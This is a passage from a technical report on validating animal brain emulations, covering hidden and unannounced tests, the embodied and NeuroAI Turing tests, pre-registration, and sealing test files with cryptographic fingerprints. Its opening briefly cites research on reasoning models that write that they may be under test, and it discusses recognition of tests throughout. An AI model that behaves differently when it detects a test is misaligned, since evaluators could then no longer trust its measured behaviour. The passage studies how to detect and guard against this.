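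Models' written output reveals much less. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the most advanced models occasionally wrote that they might be undergoing a test, but at an extremely low rate. The paper describes this rate as a lower bound, since a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. To measure any change, a tester needs two versions of the same task, one the model recognizes as a test and one it doesn't, and the second is hard to make.

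Weak cues can also add up. If the classifier's scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.7 means it can label about 64 percent of prompts correctly when half of them are tests. Ten independent cues of that strength would raise this to about 88 percent. An emulation that runs for hours could receive many small cues, such as the timing of resets or the size of the arena.

Nobody has reported an animal emulation that recognizes tests. For this to happen, at least three things would have to be true:

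- Something that reaches the emulation differs between tests and other runs.
- Some adjustable part of the model can respond to that difference.
- The builder wants the behavior to differ, or the method of tuning rewards accuracy only when the cue is present.

A faithful copy of a fly's brain would have no concept of a test, so any recognition of one would probably happen in an added part with many adjustable parameters, such as a trained interface.

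The third condition can hold without any intent to deceive. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, imagine a network that learns to tell pets from wild animals in photographs. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so the network could succeed by detecting the type of camera. A fly interface might similarly come to depend on the even lighting of a laboratory arena.

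How much an unannounced probe adds to a held-out test therefore depends on the builder. If an academic group built a simple fly model by hand, hidden tests from a varied pool probably provide most of the protection. Hiding when the model is being tested is more valuable if a company has a contract at stake or an AI system has optimized the model to pass tests.

### Running the probes

Nobody has yet run a program of unannounced probes on an animal emulation, but one could work as follows:

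1. The tester lists the arenas, stimuli and internal states to be covered, and decides how often each should occur. Internal states might include hunger, lack of sleep and recent mating.
2. A computer draws combinations at random.
3. The emulation meets each combination during an ordinary run, with no reset or other signal beforehand.
4. Live animals in the same internal state face a physical copy of the situation.
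5. The tester compares what the emulation does over many runs with what the animals do.

Another way to hide when the emulation is being tested is to record everything it does over several simulated days and choose afterward which minutes to score. No cue could reveal the choice during the run because it hasn't been made yet. However, rare events, such as an attack by a predator, may never occur in the recording.

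Testers can also check directly for test recognition by presenting the same situations both as obvious tests and in disguise. Suppose an emulation disagrees with the animals in 5 percent of the obvious tests and 25 percent of the disguised ones. About 50 tests of each kind would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Live animals should face both versions too, because a real fly may behave differently in a bare arena than in a cluttered one, and a good emulation should reproduce that difference.

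### The embodied Turing test

The comparison in the last step could take the form of an embodied Turing test. In Alan Turing's test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) proposed a version for animals, in which an artificial animal passes if its behavior is indistinguishable from that of its living counterpart. Each species would have its own test. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump between trees.

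The test measures whether the virtual beaver does the kinds of things real beavers do, about as often. It doesn't require the model to predict each movement. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) explains why by comparing weather with climate. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a given day next year, but they can say how often it rains in that month.

For a single situation, there is an exact limit on how well a judge can do. Let d be the largest difference between the probability that the animal does something and the probability that the emulation does it, over every possible set of behaviors. If a judge sees one recording that is equally likely to come from either, the chance of identifying it correctly is at most

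1/2 + d/2.

Suppose real flies flee from a shadow in 70 percent of trials, the emulation flees in 50 percent, and they otherwise behave the same. Then d is 0.2, and the best possible judge is right 60 percent of the time. The judge would need about 150 recordings to have an 80 percent chance of doing significantly better than guessing, at the usual 5 percent level.

An ordinary judge may do much worse and pass an emulation with obvious errors, because few people know how a normal fly behaves when it is hungry and short of sleep. Mineault and colleagues suggest automating the test, perhaps with artificial judges based on the judgments of people or of other animals of the same species. They warn that this needs precautions against Goodhart's law. A builder with access to an automated judge could tune the emulation until it passed, so the tester should keep both the judge and the test situations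 secret.

The most useful part of Mineault and colleagues' proposal for detecting overfitting is to observe virtual animals in a range of environments beyond those in which they were trained. They compare the risk to that of self-driving cars, which can fail in rare but critical situations that the training data hardly covered. They would also test whether a virtual animal learns as the real one does, including how learning one task interferes with another.

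Zador and colleagues proposed the embodied Turing test to improve AI, not to validate brain emulations. They suggested dividing it into a series of increasingly difficult challenges, standardizing these, and "iteratively optimizing on this series". That may be a good way to build capable robots, but it would turn the test into another known suite. To check an emulation, the test needs situations that the builder has not optimized for.

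### Situations on which rival models disagree

Random situations can be an inefficient way to compare two good models, because the models will agree in most of them. Golan and colleagues developed a method for finding the exceptions. They worked with neural networks that recognize handwritten digits and small photographs of objects. Starting from an image of random noise, a program adjusted the pixels until one network saw, say, a 7 and another saw a 3. It did this by raising the score

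min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)},

where p_A(7) is the probability, according to network A, that the image contains a 7. The score is high only if A is confident of a 7 and not a 3, while B is confident of the reverse. At least one of the networks must then be wrong, whatever people see in the image.

Golan and colleagues showed 30 people 720 such images of digits along with 100 ordinary ones. Another 60 people saw images from two batches of 420, designed to make object-recognition networks disagree. The networks that best predicted people's answers had learned what images of each kind look like as well as how to label them, but no network reached the noise ceiling.

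The best network overall was worse at predicting people's answers to ordinary digits than networks trained only to label images. Those networks often classified patterns that meant nothing to people as digits with high confidence. A tester who used only ordinary digits would therefore have chosen a model that was less like a person.

Testing emulations in situations where their predictions disagree could save many live animals. Suppose two fly emulations have both passed a test suite but disagree in 2 percent of all situations. A tester choosing situations at random would need an average of 50 to find one disagreement, and would have to measure real flies in all of them. A computer could instead search for disagreements in simulation, and only those situations would need live flies. If there is only one emulation, the tester could compare it with slightly altered copies, for example by reversing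 whether one cell type excites or inhibits other neurons.

Testing only situations where models disagree can't find errors that all the available models share, because models with the same fault will agree on the wrong answer. It may also produce patterns so strange that real flies ignore them. An emulation's error rate in these situations is also a poor guide to how often it would be wrong elsewhere, since estimating that requires situations drawn at random.

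### What a series of passes establishes

If an emulation passes n independent random probes without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the same formula as for control models that all fail a suite. For more than about 30 probes, this is close to 3/n. The table also gives the chance that emulations of different accuracy pass every probe. An emulation's accuracy is the share of situations in which it agrees with the animal, with each situation weighted by how often the tester draws it.

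| Probes, all passed | Upper limit on failure rate | 80% accurate emulation passes all | 95% accurate | 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 11% | 60% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 21% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | almost never | 0.6% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | almost never | almost never | 5% |

Thirty probes are enough to expose an emulation that is wrong in a fifth of situations, but not one that is wrong in a twentieth. Requiring a perfect record also becomes harsh as the number of probes grows, since even an emulation with 99 percent accuracy usually fails at least one of 100 probes. Testers can allow a few failures if they accept a weaker conclusion. With n probes, the upper limit on the error rate is about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

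These figures assume that the emulation behaves no better in probes than at other times. Suppose an emulation is wrong in 20 percent of situations but always behaves correctly when it recognizes a probe. If it recognizes none, it has a 0.1 percent chance of passing 30 probes. This rises to 4 percent if it recognizes half of them and to 55 percent if it recognizes nine in ten. Disguising probes carefully can therefore matter more than running more of them.

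The probes also have to be independent, so it is better to use each arena only once. If a tester runs ten probes in each of ten arenas, an emulation that has trouble with one arena may fail all ten probes there. With a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same arena, 100 probes provide about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a perfect record is about 15 percent instead of 3 percent.

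The guarantee covers only the distribution of situations that the tester sampled from. If the pool leaves out a tenth of a fly's normal life, such as everything it does at night, an emulation with a failure rate of 1 percent within the pool could be wrong almost 11 percent of the time overall. Even if the pool includes a rare situation, the probes may miss it. An event that comes up once in 1,000 draws has only a 26 percent chance of appearing in 300 probes. Testers should sample rare but important situations, such as escaping from a predator, separately and report those results on their own.

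### Live animals, hardware and used probes

Someone has to find out what real animals do in each new situation. At the earlier estimate of 96 flies per situation, thirty situations would need 2,880 flies, or 144 days of work for one person. Three hundred situations would need ten times as many flies and days. The tester can save some of this work by running the emulation first and skipping the live experiments if the emulation does something that no fly could do.

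Variation among animals also makes it harder to decide what counts as a failure. If the tester compares the emulation with the flies in 30 situations, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a perfect emulation will fail at least one comparison about 79 percent of the time. Reducing the chance of a false alarm to about 0.17 percent per comparison lowers the overall risk to 5 percent, but the tester is then more likely to miss small errors.

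The simulated situation may also differ from the real one. Mineault and colleagues write that smell and the forces on a rodent's whiskers are technically difficult to simulate. If an emulated mouse behaves oddly in a dark tunnel, the fault may be in the simulated whiskers rather than the brain. Visual probes are easier to match, but a test suite that used only vision would miss much of what a mouse does.

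A probe may not stay unannounced if the builder runs the emulation on its own computers, because the builder can inspect every input and may recognize an unusual situation before the emulation has finished responding. An independent host, like the one proposed for held-out tests, would prevent this. The tester also has to control updates. Volkswagen used software updates to install improved test recognition in existing cars, and its employees told regulators that the updates were meant to improve durability and emissions. If a builder can change the emulation between probes, the results also no longer describe a single model.

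Like a held-out test, a probe loses its value once the builder learns what happened in it. The tester can quickly draw a new situation but then has to measure live animals again. It therefore makes sense to withhold the details until the series is finished, and to count every result the builder sees against the limited number of attempts.

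## Criteria and parameters fixed before testing

Hidden tests and unannounced probes limit what a builder knows beforehand, but people can still change their standards after seeing the results. A hopeful tester may see an emulated fly come within 12 percentage points of real flies and decide that 12 is close enough. A builder may argue that a failed test was never fair. Pre-registration guards against both by fixing the tests, thresholds and analysis in a dated record before anyone knows the results. A builder can also fix the emulation's parameters in advance, so that no test result can influence them.

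### What to register

A registration for an animal emulation should specify the tests, the pass mark for each, the control models, the number of attempts, the rules for excluding data, and the result that would count as a failure of the whole method. The last item is easy to leave out, because a builder can always say one more correction would have fixed the problem. A registration could state that a method fails if its builder uses all the allowed attempts without a pass. The builder would then have to develop a new version on other animals and put it through new tests before moving on to a mouse.

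The table shows a possible entry for one behavior, turning toward an odor. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Situation | a walking fly meets a food odor that is stronger on one side, chosen at random |
| Measure | share of trials in which the fly has turned at least 20 degrees toward the odor after three seconds |
| Sample | 200 real flies, one trial each; 10,000 runs of the emulation |
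| Pass mark | the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two shares lies within ±10 percentage points |
| Controls | 59 scrambled brains, and a constant signal in place of a brain, all with the emulation's interface; the test counts only if every control fails |
| Exclusions | leave out flies that don't walk, real or simulated, and report how many; a simulated fall counts as no turn |
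| Attempts | every submitted emulation uses up one attempt, even if it crashes |
| Failure | a missed pass mark is a failed test, whatever the explanation |

The pass mark has to allow for the noise ceiling. Suppose real flies turn toward the odor in 80 percent of trials. Two groups of 200 flies would typically differ by about 4 points by chance. If the rule required agreement within 4 points, one group of real flies would fail against the other about a third of the time. With the ±10 rule, an emulation whose true rate is 10 points off has at most a 5 percent chance of passing, and a perfect one passes about 94 percent of the time. With 96 flies, the perfect emulation would pass 57 percent of the time. The registration therefore has to fix the number of flies along with the tolerance.

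The table includes a constant-signal control because some interfaces work out the fly's turns themselves. Minnick and colleagues, whose simulated flies found odor sources behind walls, used a hand-written rule that compares the odor on the fly's two sides and calculates the turn. The brain model contributes one number to this rule, the valence, which sets whether the fly turns toward or away from the odor and how strongly. When they removed the model's mushroom body, the fly reached none of three odor sources in any of 20 runs, but when they then held the valence at a constant 1.44, it reached all three in every run. They acknowledge that their experiments don't show that the connectome computes the turn. With such an interface, a test of odor-guided turning would mostly test the rule, and the constant-signal control would reveal this.

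Excluding runs can also change a result. In another experiment, Minnick and colleagues deleted the most connected 1 percent of neurons in the central brain. They excluded two of 20 runs because the simulated body had fallen over. The flies in the other 18 runs reached an average of 0.78 sources. Both excluded flies had reached none, so counting them would have lowered the average to 0.70. The paper gives both figures, but a builder with a pass mark of 0.75 would have had a strong reason to prefer 0.78.

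### What registration prevents

Registering a threshold before testing makes any later change to it obvious. Minnick and colleagues wrote down a criterion before testing whether DNa02, a steering neuron, lowers the activity of the leg motor neurons on its own side, as it seems to in living flies. The effect had to be at least three times the standard deviation of the undriven runs. On the left side, activity fell in every run, but the average drop was 0.004 spikes per second short of the 1.35 threshold. They reported this as a miss, and where they later used a looser threshold, they said so.

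Registration also exposes dropped tests. Suppose an emulation has an independent one-half chance of passing each of 20 tests. It has a 59 percent chance of passing at least ten, and a builder who reported only ten of those passes would seem to have a perfect record. If all 20 tests are in the registration, readers can ask about the other ten.

Redefining success is harder to notice because each definition may sound reasonable. In the odor test, someone could measure the turn after five seconds instead of three, or count how often the fly ends up closer to the odor. If an unfaithful emulation had an independent 5 percent chance of passing under each of five definitions, it would have a 23 percent chance of passing under at least one. Real definitions overlap, so the increase would usually be smaller.

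None of this stops a builder from tuning the emulation before the test. A public registration may even make tuning easier, since the builder can see what will be measured and how close the match must be. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, knew both the emissions limit and the test's driving sequence.

### Publishing the rules and sealing the tests

Testers can avoid this conflict by publishing the rules while keeping the situations secret. To prove later that they didn't change the situations, they can publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters computed from a file. It works like this:

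1. The tester publishes the rules, including how to draw situations, the formula for the pass mark, the controls, the exclusions and the number of attempts.
2. The tester writes the chosen situations into a file and adds a long random number.
3. A standard program such as SHA-256 computes the file's fingerprint, which has 64 characters. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
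4. The tester publishes the fingerprint in an outside archive that records the date.
5. The builder hands over the emulation and publishes a fingerprint of its files.
6. The tester measures real flies in the secret situations, publishes a fingerprint of those results, and only then runs the emulation.
7. After the last allowed attempt, the tester publishes the files. Anyone can recompute the fingerprints and check that they match.

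The pass mark should be a formula, such as "within 10 points of the flies' rate", because a numerical range such as "between 70 and 90 percent" would largely reveal which way flies turn.

The random number prevents a builder from guessing the situations in the file. The earlier example of 20 features allowed only about a million situations, so a builder could compute the fingerprint of each one within seconds on an ordinary computer and see which matches. With a long random number in the file, the builder would have to guess that too. If each situation has its own file and random number, the tester can reveal the ones already used and keep the rest secret for the next round.

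A fingerprint proves only that a file hasn't changed. The tester could still leak the file or fill it with easy tests. A dishonest tester could also publish fingerprints of ten files and later open only the most convenient one. To prevent this, the rules should state the number of files and require the tester to open them all. The tester could also seal more situations than needed, then choose which to use by public lottery after the builder has handed over the emulation.

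Builders can exploit published rules. For example, if a suite allows four failures in 150 tests, a builder can neglect any behavior that makes up only 1 percent of the pool. This is another reason to test rare but important behaviors separately.

Some connectome researchers already fingerprint their files, though those files are public. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) tested a theory on three fly connectomes. Its archived registration contains the code, the criteria, the decision rule and fingerprints of the input files, and a separate archive lists the deviations from the plan. An emulation suite would also need to keep its files secret until the end.

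### Does registration change results?

The best evidence comes from psychology, where some journals publish Registered Reports. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched this format in 2013, and over 300 journals now offer it. Reviewers assess the study plan before the researchers collect any data. If the journal accepts the plan, it guarantees publication whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the agreed methods. They may make only minor changes, with the editor's approval.

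Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the Registered Reports.

The difference is too large to be due to chance, but it has several possible causes. Scheel and colleagues suggest that Registered Reports reduce the selective publication of positive results, the number of false positives, or both. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, which would lower the percentage of positive results even if registration had no effect.

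The lower rate of positive results doesn't seem to be due to poor research. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, which argues for Registered Reports in neuroscience, describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers on 19 criteria. The Registered Reports scored much higher for rigorous methods and about the same for novelty. The ordinary papers did not score higher on any criterion.

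Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers post a plan online, has a weaker record. Among 193 psychology studies with such plans, an average of 69 percent of results were positive, compared with 68 percent among 193 similar studies without them. The preregistered studies did, however, have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116. A plan may be too vague to rule anything out, and researchers can depart from it if nobody compares it with the paper.

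This suggests that tests of animal emulations should copy the features that distinguish Registered Reports. Independent reviewers should examine the criteria before testing begins, someone other than the builder should approve any changes to them, and the tester should commit to publishing the result whether the emulation passes or fails.

### Registration in connectome studies

Registration has become fairly common in connectome research, and several studies from 2026 show what it can reveal. In Park's experiment with evolving agents, the scrambled brains led only on a secondary measure, fitness near the end of the run, and not on the registered main measure. Without registration, a researcher could have presented the secondary measure as the main one.

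Park also published a correction. In the first experiment, random changes to the agents' direction always turned them the same way, by an average of 0.025 radians (about 1.4 degrees) per step. Removing this drift lowered the fitness of the agents with real wiring by 0.174, but that of the scrambled agents by at most 0.04. The real wiring's early lead over two kinds of scrambled wiring was then no longer statistically significant. The mistake was discovered during an AI-assisted review of a draft, not through registration. But Park's protocols were dated, so readers can see which experiments came before the correction.

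The paper also lists failed runs. In one experiment, three runs ran out of memory, one of them twice, and a driver error deleted a finished run. Park restarted every affected run with the same settings before looking at any outcome. Rerunning only the runs with poor results would raise the average without improving the model.

Park chose the ±0.10 equivalence bound after the first experiment, when the size of the main effect was known, but before calculating any equivalence intervals. One of the two equivalence verdicts would not hold with a bound of ±0.075. Park also registered a prediction that one harmless-looking rewiring would stay within the ±0.10 bound. The prediction failed because the interval extended to 0.123, although the average difference was only 0.034.

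Yad and Nabila defined failure as an error above 80 degrees and registered this criterion before they moved models of the fly's compass between connectomes. One of their hypotheses was that models would do worse on wiring that differed more from their own. They reported that the data did not support it. Nearly every model had failed completely, so the results could not show a trend.

The strength of these records varies. *Pre-registered spectral and certified mixing analysis* (2026), a mathematical study of the male fly's connectome, froze its plan on September 19 and published an identical copy on September 26, the day it ran the analysis. The researchers had already found three errors in the plan, including a procedure that removed 3,693 neurons instead of the stated 3,160, and they logged these without changing the text. Liu wrote down four predictions before confirming the mushroom body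 result on new simulations, but did not register them with a third party, and concedes that file dates are not independent proof that the predictions came first. A company with money at stake should not be able to rely on its own file dates as that proof.

A test can also be flawed even when it is registered in advance. *FlyHack* (2026) examined 50 versions of a model of the fly's visual system, with predictions written into the scripts beforehand. One test used an illusion in which a pattern that flips between light and dark as it moves seems to move backward. The prediction was that at least 35 models would respond as if to backward motion, and 49 did. But the pattern was equivalent to one that really was moving backward, so the models could pass without being subject to the illusion. The paper labels the result "not diagnostic". The prediction for another test was also that at least 35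 models would pass, but only two did. The method of reading the models' output had barely worked even on ordinary moving patterns, so the researchers dropped it and reported the failure.

Minnick and colleagues had a similar problem with DNa02 and another type of steering neuron. The registered criterion was more activity in the leg motor neurons on the stimulated side. Both types met it, even though this activity turns the simulated body the wrong way. Seven of the 15 pathways met all the registered criteria, but only five would have without these two. Changing the criterion afterward would defeat the purpose of registration, so the best remedy is to report the registered result, explain the problem and correct the criterion for the next round.

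### Fixing the model as well

A builder who fixes the model in advance can't tune it toward the tests, even if they are public. Shiu and colleagues came close to doing this with their fly brain model. They adjusted only the strength of a synapse, a step Mineault describes as trial and error. Of the model's 164 tested predictions about feeding and grooming, 91 percent were correct.

Most of the predictions behind that figure came from a single screen. Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the fly extended part of its proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 of them did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. But only 14 types caused the movement, so always predicting no movement would have been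 right for 92 types, or 87 percent. The model got about 49 of the 58 predictions outside the screen right, or 84 percent.

Some of the 164 predictions were not forecasts, since the experiments already existed. For instance, the model correctly identified ten types of neuron that earlier work had shown to respond to sugar. The cases in which it contradicted expectations are more impressive. Researchers had thought a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding except when the sugar was very strong, and experiments confirmed both parts.

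Even when a model is fixed, researchers can still choose how to test it. In the screen, Shiu and colleagues stimulated each type of model neuron at 50 spikes per second. When they used 200 instead, the model made five more false predictions of movement. They reported both results, but if they had registered the test, they would have decided in advance which one counted.

### The same settings in a different fly

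In October 2026, Minnick and colleagues applied a stricter test by running the same settings on the brain and nerve cord of another fly. They wrote down the criterion for each of the 15 pathways before testing that pathway.

| Test | Living fly | Untuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar | extends the proboscis | the proboscis motor neuron fires, but only with strong input |
| Bitter added to sugar | feeding stops | the motor neuron's response falls almost to zero |
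| Water alone | a thirsty fly extends the proboscis | the motor neuron stays silent |
| Approaching object | the giant fiber, an escape neuron, triggers a jump | the giant fiber fires, but the jump motor neuron stays silent |
| Grooming command | the front legs groom | the front-leg motor neurons fire |
| Any odor | 5 to 10 percent of Kenyon cells respond | 68 percent respond |

Some of the failures have clear causes. In a living fly, electrical synapses help connect the giant fiber to the jump motor neuron, but the connectome doesn't include them. When Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand, the pathway worked. The bitter result contradicted their written prediction that the suppression would fail.

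The sugar result suggests that a parameter value chosen for one connectome may not work in another. Shiu and colleagues had chosen the synapse strength so that sugar neurons firing 100 times a second would strongly activate the proboscis motor neuron. With the same strength in the new connectome, that input had no effect, and sugar neurons firing 200 times a second made the motor neuron fire only about twice a second. One possible reason is that synapses were counted differently in the two maps. In the new one, a Kenyon cell has about 37 outgoing synapses on average, compared with about 200 in an earlier map of another fly's brain.

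Even an "untuned" model involves choices. Minnick and colleagues had to decide how to calculate the valence. They subtracted the activity of output neurons that drive avoidance from the activity of those that drive approach. With this rule, flies that had learned to associate an odor with punishment avoided it, and none of 20 reached the source. When the researchers instead added up the activity of all the output neurons and let learning change all their inputs from Kenyon cells, 19 of 20 trained flies still went to the odor. Experiments on living flies support the subtraction, and the paper reports both versions. But a builder who reported only the better one would have tuned the interface, so fixing a model before testing must include fixing its interface.

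### The cost of not tuning

An untuned model will usually be less accurate than a tuned one. Minnick and colleagues accepted this, and even left known errors in place, because they wanted to learn how much the wiring explains by itself. That is a good scientific reason, but anyone who wants a working emulation has to correct errors at some point.

Fixing every setting before testing makes a pass stronger evidence that an emulation is faithful. Suppose a faithful emulation built this way passes a suite only 60 percent of the time, because some of the borrowed settings will be slightly off, and an unfaithful one passes 5 percent of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the emulation is faithful by 12. If the rates with tuning are 95 and 50 percent, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.9. A failure, however, is stronger evidence with tuning. It cuts the odds to 10 percent of their earlier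 value, compared with about 42 percent without tuning. Because failing without tuning is fairly weak evidence against a method, a registered plan to abandon the method after one such failure would be too harsh.

A compromise is to tune the emulation by a registered rule, using measurements that are not part of the suite. Minnick and colleagues did something like this to correct the excessive response to odors. They weakened the output of one class of neurons until the share of active Kenyon cells fell into a range based on recordings from real flies. Before trying any settings, they had fixed the range and the rule for choosing among the settings that met it. The chosen setting reduced the neurons' output to 15 percent of its original strength, which lowered the share of active Kenyon cells to 6 percent.

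The correction also changed how the model learned. Before it, flies punished without any odor later avoided the odor anyway, which isn't true learning. Afterward, all 20 flies punished without odor went to the odor, while none of the 20 that had received odor and punishment together did. Because the researchers had not tuned the setting to learning, the improvement is better evidence for the model than if they had adjusted the setting until learning worked.

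For the staged plan, fixing the procedure makes more sense than fixing the numbers. A synapse strength that works in one fly's connectome may be wrong for another's, and will probably be wrong for a mouse. A builder can instead register a rule such as "set the synapse strength so that this input produces that response", along with the data to use and the point at which to stop, then follow the same steps for each new brain. The fly tests would then test the rule itself, though it could still fail on a mouse in ways that no fly test would reveal.

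## Tests of internal activity and of responses to intervention

A test suite can use hidden tests, unannounced probes and fixed criteria and still measure only behavior. Some researchers think measuring only behavior is the real weakness. Many wrong brain models can produce the same walk, but fewer should be able to produce the same activity in the same neurons.

### Correspondence instead of performance

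In its critique of the Eon fly, the Carboncopies Foundation argued that an emulation's score should depend on whether its neurons fire in the same patterns, sequences and rhythms as a living fly's. The foundation would give no extra credit for finishing a task faster or better. An AI agent, by contrast, succeeds if it gets through a maze, whatever its internal logic. The foundation compares a model judged by behavior alone to a digital display that shows the right time because someone feeds it a list of times, though anyone who opens the case can see that it isn't a clock.

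The argument fits Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between emulation and simulation. It also fits the staged plan, because the rules that builders hope to carry over to larger brains concern what happens inside the brain.

The foundation's examples include the fly's internal compass, changes between states, and activity when the fly isn't performing a task. A suite could turn them into measurements like these:

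| Test | What the tester compares |
|---|---|
| Firing patterns | how often each type of neuron fires, and in what order, while the fly walks or grooms |
| Internal compass | whether the bump of activity follows the fly's turns, and how fast it drifts in the dark |
| Changes of state | how the response to sugar changes with hunger or lack of sleep |
| Rest | ongoing activity when nothing is happening |

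Activity at rest may be the most informative of these measures for detecting overfitting, because a builder who rewards an emulation for completing tasks has no reason to adjust the emulation's activity between tasks.

Taken literally, though, the foundation's standard is too strict, because one real fly compared with another would fail it. A tester needs to know how much difference to allow.

### The NeuroAI Turing Test

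Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, proposed using other brains as the yardstick. A model passes if it differs from real brains no more than they differ from each other, in both behavior and internal activity. The internal part works as follows:

1. Record the same brain area in several animals under the same conditions.
2. Choose a measure of similarity and calculate it for every pair of animals.
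3. Calculate it between the model and each animal.
4. Use a statistical test to compare the two sets of results. The model passes if the test finds no significant difference and the model is not systematically further from the animals than they are from each other.

Neural recordings are noisy, so the raw similarity has to be corrected. For measures based on correlation, the tester splits the trials into two halves, fits a mapping from the model's activity to an animal's neurons on one half, and checks its predictions against the other half using new stimuli. The corrected score is

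r(prediction, neuron) / √(r(prediction, prediction′) × r(neuron, neuron′)).

The numerator is the correlation between the prediction and the neuron's responses. In the denominator, the first term measures how well predictions fitted on the two halves of the trials agree, and the second measures how well the neuron's own responses in the two halves agree. Feather and colleagues also adjust both terms to account for each half having fewer trials than the full set.

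For example, if the raw correlation is 0.42 and the two adjusted terms are 0.9 and 0.5, the corrected score is 0.63. The tester then puts another animal in the model's place and repeats the calculation. If that gives 0.70, the model's score is about 90 percent of the score between two animals' brains.

Several existing models are at roughly that level. Feather and colleagues cite results near 90 percent for the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, the mouse's visual cortex and brain scans of people looking at natural images. Models of the rodent entorhinal cortex, which helps with navigation, also come close. Models of the monkey's dorsomedial frontal cortex match the animals far less closely than the animals match each other. Models of human hearing also fall clearly short, and no model of a whole brain passes.

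Many of the high-scoring models are image-recognition networks not built from a connectome. If they can come within 10 percent of the measured similarity between brains, passing the test is weak evidence that a brain emulation has the right wiring. Feather and colleagues don't claim otherwise, since they want to understand intelligence, not reproduce every biological detail. They also call the test a lower bound. A study with too few neurons or stimuli can underestimate how similar brains are, which makes the test too easy to pass.

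With too few animals, a statistical test may also be unable to fail any model. Three animals give three distances between animals and three between the model and an animal, if the measure is symmetric. Even if the model's three distances are the largest of the six, the smallest p-value that a one-sided rank test can give is 1/20, or 5 percent. Significance usually requires a p-value below 5 percent, so the difference would never count as significant. A pass mark that requires the difference to lie within a stated margin, like the one in the sample registration for turning toward an odor, would avoid rewarding small studies.

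### How similarity scores can be overfitted

Feather and colleagues considered the objection that Goodhart's law would apply to their test. They replied that the test isn't tied to one measure, that researchers usually report several, and that models' scores have tended to level off or fall rather than keep rising. This is reasonable evidence about past research, but most of those models learned to recognize objects or perform other tasks, whereas an emulation's builder would have a strong reason to fit the recordings themselves.

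In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random numbers rather than a brain model and adjusted them to increase their similarity to recordings from monkeys. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either the color or the movement of dots. Two common similarity measures nearly reached their maximum before the artificial data contained as much information as the real neurons about which feature the monkey was attending to.

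One of the two measures, centered kernel alignment (CKA), gives most of its weight to the largest patterns of activity. If a single pattern is replaced by noise, CKA is approximately the sum of the squared variances of the remaining patterns divided by the same sum for all the patterns. In a brain area with two independent patterns, one responsible for 90 percent of the variance and the other for 10 percent, a model that gets the first right and the second completely wrong scores 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. A different measure, angular Procrustes, gives the same model about 0.71. If the smaller pattern carries the memory of an odor, a tester using CKA could pass an emulation that lacks that memory.

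Cloos and colleagues also found that the measures disagreed about which of several models was most like the brain, and that no single threshold worked for all datasets. An angular Procrustes score of 0.5 could be good for one dataset, while another required more than 0.8. A builder who could choose the measure after seeing the results could probably find one that made the emulation look good. But some measures are harder to satisfy than others. In the dataset the researchers examined, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not the reverse.

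Similarity scores can also miss a change in how a network divides work among its neurons. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and pushed some to develop neurons that specialized in one digit. CKA was 0.976 with or without the specialization, and two other standard measures showed no significant change. Yet the specialized networks correctly recognized 28 percent of heavily blurred digits, compared with 32 percent for the others. In recordings from mice, Bertram and colleagues found that a well-chosen 5 percent of the neurons was enough to bring most of the scores close to their maximum. Most of an emulation's neurons could therefore be wrong without lowering its score much.

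Emulations allow a stricter comparison than image-recognition networks do. No unit in an image-recognition network corresponds to a particular monkey neuron, so researchers have to fit a mapping between the two, and a flexible mapping can hide errors much as the digital sphinx's decoder did. Each neuron in an emulation built from a connectome has a known counterpart in the animal, at least by type, so testers can compare the two directly without fitting a mapping.

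The present fly brain model would probably do badly on a test that compared individual cells. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, argues that the model's simple neurons support predictions about populations but not single cells. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that the model also leaves out neuron shapes and receptor dynamics, among other details. A test suite would have to set its level of detail in advance, perhaps by comparing neuron types instead of individual cells.

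### Intervention tests

In an intervention test, the tester silences or stimulates the same neurons in the animal and the emulation and compares the changes. Zanichelli and colleagues want test suites to include these causal perturbations. Shiu and colleagues ran a test of this kind in a screen that activated 106 types of fly neuron.

Interventions can distinguish models whose undisturbed activity looks the same. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, simulated two circuits, each with two areas, A and B. A sent signals to B in both circuits, but B sent signals back in only one. They adjusted the circuits so that their undisturbed activity was almost identical, with both areas becoming active together in about half of the trials.

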